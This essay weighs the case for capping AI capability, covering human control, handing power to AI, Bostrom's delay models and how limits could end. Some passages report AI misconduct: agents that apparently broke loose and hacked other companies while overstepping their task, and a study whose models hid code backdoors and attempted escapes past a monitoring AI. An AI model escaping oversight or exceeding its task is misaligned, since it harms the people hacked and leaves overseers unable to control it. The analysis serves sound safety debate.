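A better objection is that checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes a while by hand, but checking 89 × 97 takes one multiplication. Software can likewise check a formal mathematical proof line by line, even if no living mathematician could have found it. In fields like these, AI could be far better than people without escaping their control.

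Many of the questions people would most like to ask a superintelligence have answers that are hard to check. For example, there is no quick way to check whether a new constitution will work well for fifty years. It is also much easier to check that a computer program does what its author promised than to check that it does nothing else, which requires ruling out every hidden function. How far AI can safely surpass people therefore differs between fields, and the danger is greatest where answers are hard to check and mistakes are hard to undo.

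Even with an off switch, somebody still has to notice that something is wrong. Anthony Aguirre, who proposed the caps on computing power, lists five requirements for meaningful human control in *Control Inversion*. People must be able to comprehend the system, change its goals, set boundaries on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. Only the first is about understanding. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) formally define a system that accepts instructions to shut down, and prove that such a system shuts down when it should, leaves people their autonomy and avoids harming its users. That is a useful target for engineers, but a person can use an off switch well only if they know when to press it.

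### Why good intentions might not be enough

Pachocki's *An Alien Mind* is the fullest statement by someone at OpenAI of why people might become unable to understand AI. He recalls staying at the office with a colleague one night in mid-2023, after their first convincing results with reasoning models, trying to absorb the fact that they would live to see machines meaningfully smarter than themselves. Three years later, he writes that AI "is grown more than designed". Developers repeat a simple optimisation step using vast computing power, which produces a system too complex for anyone to describe fully. Researchers can find small mechanisms inside it, much as neuroscientists do in a brain. But he adds that results become harder to interpret as models become more capable, and that machine intelligence is so unlike human intelligence that people increasingly struggle to say how capable a model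 is.

However, most of this concerns how developers build AI rather than how far AI is ahead of people. Researchers do not fully understand much weaker models either. Better science could in principle make a model of a given ability easier to understand, which would allow a wider gap between AI and people. The premise also needs a reason why people could not understand a model far more capable than they are, even with excellent tools for looking inside it.

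Aguirre argues that even if researchers solved alignment perfectly, AI would still differ so much from people in speed, complexity and depth of thought that human control would be impossible or meaningless. He compares the situation to that of a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth of the speed of her company. During what feels to her like one five-day week, the company gets through 250 working days, or about a year of business. Even if every employee is loyal and honest, she spends the week reading summaries of decisions they made months earlier in their time, and by the time she objects to one, they have already done a great deal of work that depends on it.

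If speed were the only problem, the company could stop and wait for her, but it could then fall behind competitors that don't wait. In his talk *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, the AI researcher John Schulman argues that companies run by AI could operate much faster than companies run by people, and that the same might be true of armies and governments. Waiting is therefore realistic only if competitors wait too. This is a reason for a shared rule about how AI operates, and the rule would apply even to a fast AI that was no cleverer than a person.

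Depth is harder to fix, because people may lack the concepts they need to judge an AI's advice. If a present-day engineer advised Louis XIV on whether to build a nuclear power station near Versailles, she could explain that a certain metal gets hot and boils water, and he would understand. But even if she were honest, patient and loyal to him, he couldn't judge whether the reactor was safe, because he wouldn't know enough even to ask the right questions. He could test her on smaller things, such as a better pump for the fountains, and come to trust her. His safety would then depend far more on her competence and good will than on his own judgment.

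The king could also study physics, or the engineer could propose only machines the king can understand. A well-meaning AI might likewise restrict itself to plans that people can follow. That would preserve control in practice, but only while the AI kept to the restriction, and people would find it difficult to tell whether it was doing so. The third premise is plausible on the whole, but nobody knows how wide the gap has to be before it becomes true.

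### Can weaker AI supervise stronger AI?

People might not need to understand the strongest model if they can rely on another AI that does. Researchers call this scalable oversight. In its most ambitious version, a trusted weak model supervises a somewhat stronger one. If the stronger model passes, it supervises the next, and so on.

How well this works as the gap grows is something that Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure. They had language models play four games in which one side, the Guard, tries to catch or contain the other, called Houdini:

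- In *Mafia*, five villagers try to work out which player is secretly eliminating them.
- In *Debate*, a judge has to decide which of two models is defending the right answer.
- In *Backdoor Code*, one model hides a harmful function in a program and another inspects the program for it.
- In *Wargames*, an AI at a fictional company tries to escape while a monitoring AI tries to stop it, and a third model narrates what happens.

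The researchers matched the models against each other and gave each one two Elo ratings, one as Guard and one as Houdini. Elo is a rating system used in chess, in which a player rated 400 points above an opponent should win about ten games for every one they lose. The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general rating, which comes from a website where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer.

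The balance between the two sides varied a lot. In Debate and Wargames, more capable models were better Guards but hardly better Houdinis, which is encouraging for supervision. In Backdoor Code, extra ability helped the attacker more than the inspector. More capable attackers were more likely to produce a working backdoor, but they were no better at hiding one.

The researchers used these results to estimate how well a chain of supervisors would work. A longer chain has a smaller gap at each step, but every step has to succeed. If each of ten steps works 95% of the time, the whole chain works only about 60% of the time. With the best number of steps for each game, the estimated chance of success across a gap of 400 points was roughly 10% in Backdoor Code and Wargames, 14% in Mafia and 52% in Debate. The Debate figure is much less encouraging than it looks, because a judge who tosses a coin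 gets half of all debates right. In general, supervision became less reliable as the gap grew.

These percentages come from curves that the researchers fitted to single matches, without running the chains, and are not the odds of keeping a real AI system under control. They assume that the steps are independent, but one undetected failure could easily cause the next. The models schemed because they were instructed to, and pretending to escape in a story is very different from escaping. The hidden backdoors were often obvious to a human reader. The models also date from early 2025 or before, so the ratings are weak evidence about a system far beyond any person. At most, the direction of the result and the finding that some kinds of supervision hold up much better than others may carry over to real systems.

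Even so, the study indicates that weaker AI can probably replace some human understanding, so the control argument's fourth premise is too strong. But this substitute also gets worse as the gap widens between a new model and the strongest model that people already have good reason to trust. The argument therefore favours a limit on the size of each step in capability. It does not by itself rule out any final level, as long as each trusted model can help people check the next.

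Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, has defended a version of this hope, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*. Barak wants people to stay in charge by using AI for monitoring, and aligned systems to stay ahead of misaligned ones. He also thinks the current path leads quickly to a loss of control and that his approach would need a cap on the rate of progress, but he does not know how to set one.

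### The argument from agency

So far, control has been valuable as insurance against an AI's mistakes. Someone certain that an AI would make no mistakes might see no further use for control. The argument from agency is meant for that person, because it does not depend on the AI making mistakes.

An AI far wiser than any human government might run the world well and keep people healthy, rich and safe. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, objects that people would be kept in comfort but would no longer decide the direction of their civilisation. She finds it difficult to see what democracy would mean there, or when most of humanity would have agreed to the arrangement. People could presumably still hold elections, but if the AI always knew better, their votes would change what happened only when they were mistaken and the AI allowed the mistake.

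In an older version of this argument, Philip Pettit and other political philosophers hold that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, even if the master never interferes, because the master could interfere at any time and the slave could not stop him. Everyone would be in roughly that position under a benevolent superintelligence. Its kindness would improve their lives but give them no power over it.

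Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, gives a much smaller example of what people might lose. A friend who had never speedrun the video game *Pokémon Blue* asked Claude to optimise a computer-assisted attempt to finish it as fast as possible. After a couple of days of prompting, he had a world record. This is progress for someone who wanted to see the fastest possible run, but less rewarding for someone who wanted to become good at something. The argument from agency extends this reaction to governing the world.

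The argument has a gap, though, because it is an objection to AI having power over people, and intelligence is not the same as power. People could ignore a superintelligence that only gave advice. The argument supports a limit on intelligence only if people would eventually follow advice that was nearly always right, or would have to follow it to keep up with rivals who did. O'Shei's programmers, who may refuse AI tools but lose their jobs if they do, are a modest example of this competitive pressure. It is uncertain whether whole countries would behave the same way, but their incentives would be similar.

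### The dispute over handing control to AI

Some people think that handing power to an AI would be right under the right conditions. The blogger Scott Alexander, whom Teslo quotes, imagines a godlike AI that people have found to be fully aligned, and asks why they should not tell it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". If the AI wants what is best for people and is better than they are at achieving it, then they will do worse than it would on every decision they keep for themselves, and some of those decisions will lead to deaths.

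Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reports that defenders of this view compare it to self-driving cars, arguing that people ought to drive far less once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers. The comparison works well for tasks with an agreed goal and a long record of results. But the passenger in a self-driving car still chooses where to go. Alexander's proposal would also let the AI choose the destination, and accident statistics cannot settle people's disagreements about destinations.

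His proposal also depends on people having found that the AI is fully aligned. Teslo asks how they could ever establish this. Her question is hard to answer because, as in the control argument, the further ahead the AI is, the less able people are to test its values. If the test turned out to be wrong, a handover might be impossible to reverse. Someone can agree with Alexander about the ideal case and still think that nobody will ever be entitled to act on it.

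Many people in the field expect a handover without wanting one. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls this expectation the "silent consensus" of the AI industry. He said at Harvard that people share it because they think a handover is inevitable, not because they think it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). An employee of a large AI company told Teslo much the same, adding that a handover was still better than everybody dying. Every alternative to a handover that Mowshowitz knows of is at least as bad, except not building superintelligent AI. If he is right, anyone who rejects a handover has a strong reason to want a ceiling on AI capability.

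It is unclear how widespread this view is. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, reports Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community supports a handover, but this is one observer's impression, not a survey. Mills cites people familiar with discussions inside Anthropic who say that some employees think humanity should in many cases hand over authority if it can do so safely. She also quotes Amodei as saying in February that society would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI.

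Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will to AI. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes a post in which he wrote that AI should stay under "legitimate democratic processes" and that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up self-determination. Mowshowitz says that, as far as he knows, this matches Amodei's other public statements. Williams does not believe the denial, and points to Amodei's essays and to more explicit remarks by other Anthropic leaders.

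Some of the disagreement comes from using one word both for handing AI a particular decision and for handing it government. A hospital that lets AI choose drug doses can take that decision back the next week if patients do badly. But if a society lets AI decide which decisions people may take back, it has handed over its government. Amodei's remarks about safety-critical cases are compatible with rejecting this second kind of handover. However, a long series of sensible handovers of the first kind could leave people unable to run anything by themselves, and the right to take a decision back would then be of little use.

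### Wrong goals or a wide gap?

In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) also want to stop superintelligence, but their concern is that it will have the wrong goals, which has little to do with how well people understand it. The group includes Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in the same year. The group argues that AI will not stop at human level, that superintelligent AI is very likely to pursue goals of its own, and that with anything like present methods those goals are very likely to be wrong. They expect a superintelligence with the wrong goals to lead to human extinction.

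Wrong goals can do damage long before that. Yudkowsky, Soares and Duncan Sabien (2026) write in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* that AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May 2026 and were hacking other companies by July. Pachocki notes that in one of these attacks the agents followed a rule against manipulating people but ignored the spirit of what they had learned elsewhere about staying within their task. These agents were not vastly smarter than the people responsible for them, so a limit on the gap in intelligence would not have prevented the attack, but better goals might have.

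If researchers could prove that a far superhuman AI had exactly the right goals, Yudkowsky and Soares's main objection to building it would disappear. Teslo's objection would remain. So would Altman and Brockman's, because people still could not follow what the AI was doing.

The two views therefore support different limits. If the danger comes from wrong goals, the limit should be below the point where a misaligned AI could defeat humanity's defences. How well people understand the AI matters only for finding out what its goals are, and the limit is no longer needed once researchers know how to get the goals right. If the danger comes from the gap between AI and people, the limit has to be set relative to people's abilities. It can rise as people and their tools improve, but it is still needed after alignment is solved.

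For now the difference is mostly theoretical, because nobody can prove that a superintelligence has the right goals. Pachocki seems to hold both views. He wants AI to keep human values whether or not it thinks anyone is watching, and fears that "an alien intellect exceeding our own" will leave people behind. Someone who holds both views should want the lower of the two limits.

### Drawing a line on a continuum

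One difficulty with limiting how intelligent AI becomes is that no single small increase seems to cross the limit. If a model that scores 150 on some scale is safe, then one that scores 150.01 is surely safe too. The same reasoning applies to 150.02, and after enough steps a developer can justify any score.

Philosophers call this pattern the sorites paradox, or the paradox of the heap. Removing one grain from a heap of sand always seems to leave a heap, yet repeating this eventually leaves a single grain. A heap still differs from a single grain even though there is no sharp boundary between them, and some levels of AI could likewise be less safe than others without a sharp boundary.

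With AI there is a further reason to distrust the small steps, since a step can look harmless and still carry some risk. Engels and colleagues point out that if each round of supervision fails with probability p, and one failure is enough to lose control for good, the chance of still being in control after n rounds is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If p, the chance of losing control in each round, is 1%, each round looks fairly safe, but the chance of still being in control after 69 rounds is only about 50%. If p is 10%, that chance falls below 50% after seven rounds. A panel that approves each new model because it is hardly riskier than the last could judge every comparison correctly and still approve a series of models that probably ends in disaster.

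Moving limits have a similar weakness, because the permitted gains add up. If each new model is allowed to be 10 points ahead of people using the last approved model, and those people are as capable as that model, then after eight approvals AI could be 80 points ahead of people without AI help. To track this, the parties would have to measure every model against the same starting point as well as against the previous model.

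Lawmakers often deal with boundaries like these. People are hardly wiser voters on their eighteenth birthday than the day before, and driving at 31 miles an hour is hardly more dangerous than driving at 30. Engels and colleagues mention that the United States requires the risk of damage to a nuclear reactor's core to stay below one in 10,000 per year, though a reactor slightly over that line is hardly more dangerous than one slightly under it. Lawmakers draw such lines so that everyone knows the rule in advance, officials cannot bend it for their friends, and people have a definite point at which to stop. There may be several reasonable places for the line, and lawmakers only have to choose one of them.

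This answers the objection that no line could be justified, but it gives much less help in deciding where to put this one. Lawmakers setting a speed limit could look at crashes at 20, 40 and 70 miles an hour, and change the limit if they got it wrong. Nobody has observed a society with AI at the levels in question, and a limit set too high might be impossible to correct. People also haven't agreed on what the scale should measure, as the problems with perplexity and ability indices show.

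A limit set too low can be raised later, which is a sound reason to leave a margin, as engineers do with bridges. But no margin removes the risk entirely, so the same reasoning would justify an even lower limit each time someone applied it. Where to set the limit depends partly on what people would give up by stopping there.

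## What would people lose by stopping at a limit?

About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from diseases of old age and other medical conditions. If a superintelligence could cure those conditions, many people it could have saved would die each year that a limit kept developers from building it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom develops this argument in detail in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026).

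### Bostrom's case for moving quickly

Yudkowsky and Soares hold that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom answers that without it everyone will die anyway, most within a few decades. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. The patient is far more likely to die on the operating table than on any given day of waiting, but the daily risk adds up, and a successful operation would bring many years of better health.

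His simplest model compares building superintelligence now with never building it. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If the launch goes well, new medicine keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

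This is true for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would be 33%.

This test uses only an average, though. A launch that was certain to kill 96% of people and let the rest live for 1,400 years would also pass, because 4% of 1,400 is 56, but few people would think that launch was worthwhile.

In practice developers can also choose *when* to launch. Bostrom's next model assumes that safety research reduces the risk by a fixed proportion each year, while people go on dying of other causes. The delays that maximise life expectancy are as follows:

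| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk now | 20% risk now | 50% risk now | 80% risk now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long delays make sense only when the risk is high and safety research is fairly slow. If research is fast, it soon removes most of the risk, and if it is extremely slow, waiting reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths that occur during the delay.

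Some of these answers depend heavily on the assumptions. For example, with a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year, the best choice in the table is to launch at once. If people care 3% less about each later year, the best delay becomes 29 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, launching at once is best again. If extra years also matter less to someone who already has a long life ahead, the best delay becomes 4.4 years.

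Bostrom's practical advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a finished system to study, so he would hurry to that point and pause there before deploying the system widely. In one scenario, the system is five years away and today's risk is 20%. The best pause is about nine months, and if developers could also speed up the earlier work, they should launch 3.7 years ahead of schedule. These results depend on his assumption that risk falls at a rate of 70% a year in the first few months of the pause and much more slowly after about a year. He would therefore accept a limit if it were very high and brief.

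Waiting would also harm some people more than others. Many 80-year-olds would die during a decade-long wait for a safer launch that a healthy 25-year-old would probably survive. Bostrom adds that people who are poor or ill have less to lose and more to gain from a risky launch, so a policy that gives them extra weight should favour launching earlier.

### What one year of delay costs

A simpler calculation gives the price of a single year. About 62 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year. Suppose that superintelligence would end all those deaths at once. A year's delay then costs 62 million lives, and it pays for itself, in present lives alone, if it cuts the risk of human extinction by at least

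62 million ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 0.75 percentage points

If a year of safety research takes the risk from 10% to 9%, the delay is worth it. If it only takes the risk to 9.5%, it is not. (The exact break-even point is slightly lower, because waiting costs nothing in the cases where the launch would have killed everyone anyway.)

If superintelligence could prevent only a tenth of deaths, the break-even point would fall to 0.075 percentage points, so a drop from 10% to 9.9% would be enough.

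Counting years of life instead of lives can also lower the break-even point, since most people who die are old. Suppose that those who die in a year would have lived another 15 years if cured, while the average living person has 40 years left. A year's delay would lose 930 million years of life and extinction would take 328 billion, so the break-even point is about 0.28 percentage points. But if superintelligence would give everyone 1,400 years, each person who dies waiting loses about as much as each person the AI might kill, and the break-even point returns to about 0.75.

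Whether a delay saves lives therefore depends heavily on the initial risk. If the risk is 20% and research removes a tenth of it each year, the first year of delay lowers it by two percentage points, well above break-even. If the risk is 2%, the same research lowers it by only 0.2 points, and the delay causes more deaths than it prevents. Someone who thinks the risk is that low has a good reason to oppose a limit.

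This calculation also exposes a problem with Bostrom's table. To get a life expectancy of 40 years, he assumes that one person in 40 dies each year, whatever their age. At that rate about 200 million people would die in the first year of waiting, more than three times as many as actually do. Real deaths come mostly in old age, and much of the world's population is young. His formula for the best delay is

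t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

where p is the risk now, r is the rate at which it falls, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after the launch. For a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, r is 0.105. With Bostrom's m₀ of 2.5%, the best delay is 8 months. With the actual death rate of 0.75%, it is about 11 years. The people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, but even at 1% a year the formula gives more than 8 years. On his own premises, then, the case for hurrying is considerably weaker than the table suggests.

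### If future generations count

Bostrom counts only people alive today. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he said he would not defend this as the correct view all things considered, but thinks it may be part of a more plausible one. A commenter there objected that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality.

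The mathematician Olle Häggström criticizes Bostrom more harshly in *Full speed ahead!*, saying that he leaves out future generations, most of what people want, and consent. Häggström thinks the average person, offered a thousand-year life in return for even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe, would find the offer crazy. A heart patient can refuse an operation, but a developer who launches superintelligence puts everyone at risk at once, and Häggström wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree first.

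If we count future people, a much smaller cut in the risk of extinction is enough to justify a delay. About 130 million babies are born each year. If that continued for another 10,000 years, 1.3 trillion people would be born, roughly 160 times as many as are alive now. If preventing a life is as bad as ending one, a year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk of extinction by 0.005 percentage points. Many people think preventing a life is much less bad, but even if it counts only a tenth as much, the cut needed is only about 0.045 points.

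Deaths from old age then hardly matter to the decision, but other threats to humanity's survival do. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, points out that a well-behaved superintelligence could reduce most of these threats, so a delay leaves people exposed to them for longer. Waiting lowers the total risk only if it reduces the risk from AI by more than the other threats add in the meantime. Binder (2021) modeled this trade-off in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* and was surprised to find that accepting a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found that selfish developers who value their own survival should accept even more risk.

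Nobody knows how large the other dangers are. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) compares forecasts by subject experts with those of superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The yearly risk of extinction during the dangerous period ahead is 143 times as high on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. The paper's author finds the superforecasters more convincing. If they are right, waiting adds little danger, and the case for a limit is stronger. If the experts are right, a long delay might be a serious mistake even for someone who cares mainly about the distant future. On this view, a limit that nobody ever lifted could itself count as a catastrophe.

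### Would narrower AI be enough?

The comparison so far has been between superintelligence and today's medicine, but a ceiling would still allow a great deal of AI, which would keep finding treatments. People would lose only the benefits that superintelligence would provide beyond those of the permitted systems. If permitted AI could prevent half of the deaths that superintelligence would prevent, the break-even point for a year's delay would also halve.

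Aguirre thinks most of the benefit is available without superintelligence. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, he argues for "Tool AI", which people can control. He wants to prohibit systems that are highly autonomous, general and very capable all at once. He would allow systems with only one or two of these properties, though some would need careful management. AlphaGo, for example, is far better than any person at the board game Go but cannot do anything else.

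Medical research could use many tools like that. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins does not need to understand politics or make its own plans. Aguirre would give such programs to existing biologists and chemists instead of replacing them with "a million digital geniuses" in a server farm. He admits that cures would take longer and calls this "a real cost", but he argues that almost everyone will still benefit if people wait until superintelligence is safe, whereas a disaster cannot be undone.

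The argument for patience roughly holds for a short wait, because more than 99% of the people now alive would still be there to benefit after one year. But after ten years at today's death rate, over 600 million people would have died, and after half a century most of today's adults would be dead. The argument gets weaker the longer the wait lasts, unless the tools available in the meantime are good enough to keep people alive.

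People might lose less by stopping at a limit if medicine could advance without general AI. Bostrom imagines that people become confident that medicine will reduce age-related decline by 90% within five years, without any general AI. Waiting 50 years for superintelligence would then carry about the same risk of death as waiting less than ten years does today. He doubts that AI short of superintelligence will lower death rates quickly, but he agrees that such a breakthrough would justify a much longer delay. Funding narrow medical AI therefore both saves lives and reduces what people would lose under a limit.

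It is less clear that AI systems built as tools would remain so once combined. Aguirre suggests joining several of them, along with ordinary software, into larger systems that people can follow. He accepts that such a system might be very general and very capable as a whole. If it could also choose its own research questions and run its own experiments, it would have all three properties he wants to keep apart. The limit would have to apply to the combined system, and some benefits that seemed safely below it might turn out to be above it.

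### Would institutions delay the benefits anyway?

Bostrom assumes death rates fall as soon as a launch succeeds. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give a reason to doubt this in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of society's transformation will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what AI can do. Their example is medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years.

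Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). OpenAI leaders Altman and Pachocki also compare it to electricity in *Built for broad benefit* (2026), noting that electricity did not transform every household overnight and that many of its benefits reached people unevenly.

How much people would lose under a ceiling depends on how institutions slow progress. Suppose that every new drug needs ten years of trials. A cure discovered in 2030 reaches patients in 2040, so if a ceiling delays the discovery until 2031, patients wait an extra year, until 2041. Now suppose instead that hospitals can test only 100 drugs a year and that permitted AI already proposes 1,000 good ones. Unless a smarter model was much better at picking the drugs that work, it would add little, and a ceiling would cause few extra deaths until hospitals could run more trials.

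Kapoor and colleagues want to remove such obstacles. They ask whether computer simulations could replace part of drug testing, and how regulators could work faster. Reforms like these could save lives with or without a limit on AI. But if they succeed, smarter AI becomes more useful, so people would lose more by stopping at a limit.

The three researchers do not support a ceiling. They criticise people who rely mainly on slowing down AI to keep society safe, and they call resilience, society's ability to withstand harm, the most neglected defence. If institutions slow AI's benefits, they may also slow some of its dangers, which would make a limit less necessary. But the two effects are not quite equal, because a company needs a regulator's approval before it can sell a new drug, while a criminal can use AI to break into a hospital's computers without anyone's approval.

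### Would a limit protect the leading companies?

A limit might also leave power with the few companies that are already ahead. They could afford the tests and audits it requires, while a small new company might not, and they might help write the rules. A badly designed limit could therefore weaken the competition that Altman and Brockman value.

A ceiling on its own tends to narrow the leader's advantage, though, because it stops the leader first. Suppose the leading company's model scores 150 on some index, its rival's scores 140, and both gain 15 points a year. With a ceiling of 155, the leader has to stop after four months. The rival reaches the same level after a year, and from then on they must compete on price and service. A speed limit of 5 points a year would keep them 10 points apart for as long as it lasted. So if a ceiling does entrench the leaders, the cause is mainly the costs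 and exemptions that come with it. For example, a rule that let companies keep models they had already trained above the limit would give the leaders an advantage that nobody else could legally match.

Power might become far more concentrated without a limit. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) warns of a future in which "a small handful of companies" control superintelligence, and says he would much prefer power to be decentralised. He hopes to achieve this by giving as many people as possible access to general AI. But customers who can use a system do not control it, because the company can change the terms or withdraw the service. Aguirre shares Altman's worry, but thinks the most important step against concentrated power is to prevent superintelligence altogether, since it would give enormous power either to whoever controls it or to the AI itself.

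Open-weight models let small companies and poor countries use AI without depending on a supplier, but users can remove most of their safety measures. Aguirre would restrict the release of powerful open-weight models and look for other ways to spread the benefits, such as public or nonprofit developers and public ownership of shares in large AI companies. Governments could adopt these policies alongside a limit on capability, though the leading companies would have strong reasons to resist them.

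### Would people be less able to defend themselves?

Developers who stop at a limit also give up whatever help a smarter system could offer against other dangers. Altman expects that very capable models may make it easier to create new pathogens. He wants defences that work against any pathogen, and he wants AI to help secure the software everyone depends on. Bostrom adds that more advanced AI might help reduce the dangers from existing AI, so a pause prolongs the world's exposure to them.

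Much of this defence does not need superintelligence. Better ventilation, stockpiles of masks and faster vaccine production would help against many diseases, and the main obstacles are money and organisation. In computer security, Aguirre proposes a national effort to use AI tools to rewrite existing software so that people can verify it is secure. If the limit applied to each model's ability, defenders could also run more copies of the models they have, which would help with work that is easy to divide up, such as searching millions of lines of code for flaws.

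Extra copies of an AI might be of little use against an attacker with a much smarter one. If everybody obeys the limit, attackers are held to it too, and defenders may have more chips and staff. But if a criminal group or a hostile state secretly builds something far above the limit, defenders who obeyed it may be unable to understand the attack, let alone stop it. How much the limit weakens defence therefore depends heavily on how well it is enforced, and so partly on rivalry between companies and states.

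Governments might be tempted to exempt their own defence work from the limit. Bostrom warns that a national security exemption could push AI development into the military, with more emphasis on destructive uses and less democratic oversight. A narrower exemption for vaccine design or software repair would be safer, but only if it were restricted to specialised tools. A general system good enough to find every flaw in a country's software could also exploit those flaws, so exempting it would allow the kind of AI the limit was meant to prevent.

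## Would the limit be temporary or permanent?

Nearly all of these losses grow each year a limit stays in place, so a two-year limit is a very different proposal from a permanent one. People who call for limits on AI often do not say which they mean, and the two are easy to confuse in ordinary English.

### A permanent limit and a permanent practice of limiting

Take the sentence "there should always be a limit on how capable AI is". It can express either of these claims:

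- There is some level that AI may never exceed.
- At every time, there is some level that AI may not exceed at that time.

The upper claim describes a permanent limit, and the lower one only a permanent practice of limiting. In the notation used earlier, a permanent limit means that a single number M satisfies A(t) ≤ M in every year t. A permanent practice of limiting requires only that each year has its own limit L(t). These limits may differ from year to year, so the practice can be permanent without any single limit being permanent.

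Suppose the limit is 1 in the first year and the parties raise it by 1 every year, to 2, 3, 4 and so on. A limit is in force every single day, yet no level is out of reach for good. Developers who want to get past 50 only have to wait until year 51. Now suppose instead that each increase is half as large as the one before, so that the limits are 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on. The limit in year n is

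L(n) = 2 − 1/2ⁿ⁻¹

which goes up every year and never reaches 2. AI may then never exceed 2, even if the parties have never mentioned that number.

Smaller and smaller increases do not guarantee a permanent limit, though. If the parties raise the limit by 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4, it goes from 1 to 1.5, 1.83, and 2.08. The limit doesn't pass 5 until year 83 or 10 until year 12,367, but it eventually passes every number. For the first two years, these limits are identical to the ones that never pass 2. Nobody can tell from the increases so far whether there is a level the parties will never allow, so the parties have to state whether there is one.

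Repeatedly setting limits can also fail to restrict developers. If the parties choose each limit after seeing the newest model, they can always set it at the level of the best existing model, and no developer will ever break it. The limits restrict developers only if the parties set them in advance and keep to them when somebody wants to go further.

Altman and Brockman's "evolving limits" are a practice of limiting AI, but the two executives do not say whether there is also a level that AI should never exceed. Constantin reports that they leave this to society, which could settle on a final level or on one that it revises every few years. Landymore quotes Altman as saying that the limits "can increase over time", which means they may rise but don't have to. Altman and Brockman also don't say whether the practice of limiting should ever end, for example if safeguards became extremely good.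 Downes complains that the proposal amounts to no limits, and he is right that it contains no permanent one.

A permanent cap on AI's lead over people would not permanently cap AI's ability, because people can become more able. Suppose AI is never allowed to be more than 20 points ahead of people, and people with approved tools gain 5 points a year. AI could then gain 100 points in 20 years without its lead growing. The choice of scale can also make limits seem more final than they are. Log-perplexity has a floor, so any series of limits on it has a final bound, but ability may keep rising after the score has almost stopped falling.

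### How a limit can end

A limit can end on a set date, when somebody meets a condition, or when the people in charge decide to end it at a regular review. It can also be meant to be permanent.

A limit that ends on a set date is the easiest kind to understand and the hardest to justify, because AI does not become safe on a particular day. Under Anthropic's 14-day wait, the company may use its new model to improve the next one from day 15, whether or not its researchers have learned anything by then. The open letter of March 2023 also named a length of time, asking for a pause of at least six months. Others have only a rough length in mind. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Thomas Larsen helped to write *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress. In July 2026 they and four co-authors published a plan for slowing down, and Larsen told Axios, in *First look* (2026),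 that development should take "many, many years, maybe a decade or so". Delay does give society more time to prepare and to solve the problems, as Kokotajlo argued, but society may not use that time.

A limit that ends when a condition is met lasts as long as the problem does, if the condition is well chosen. Its length depends on how hard the condition is to meet. Suppose the chance of meeting it is q in each year. The average wait is then 1/q years, which is two years if q is 50%, 20 years if it is 5% and 1,000 years if it is 0.1%. If q is zero, the limit is permanent, even if it was described as temporary. If q is close to 1, the limit is temporary but hardly worth having. For example, a rule that a developer must publish a safety report before going further would stop nobody if the developer also judged the report.

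A condition for lifting the limit can be impossible to meet because it requires certainty, the agreement of a party that will never agree, or evidence that only the forbidden activity could produce. Requiring several conditions at once also lengthens the wait. If two independent conditions each hold in one year out of five, both hold in the same year only once every 25 years on average.

When a limit is reviewed regularly, how long it lasts depends heavily on what happens if the reviewers cannot agree. Suppose seven countries run the limit, any decision takes five votes, and four countries want to lift the limit while three want to keep it. Neither side has five votes, so the limit stays if the rules require a vote to lift it and lapses if they require a vote to renew it. Short renewals can also add up to a very long limit. The Dickey–Wicker Amendment, which bars US federal funding for research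 that destroys human embryos, is a clause in a yearly spending bill. Congress first passed it in 1996 and has renewed it year after year since.

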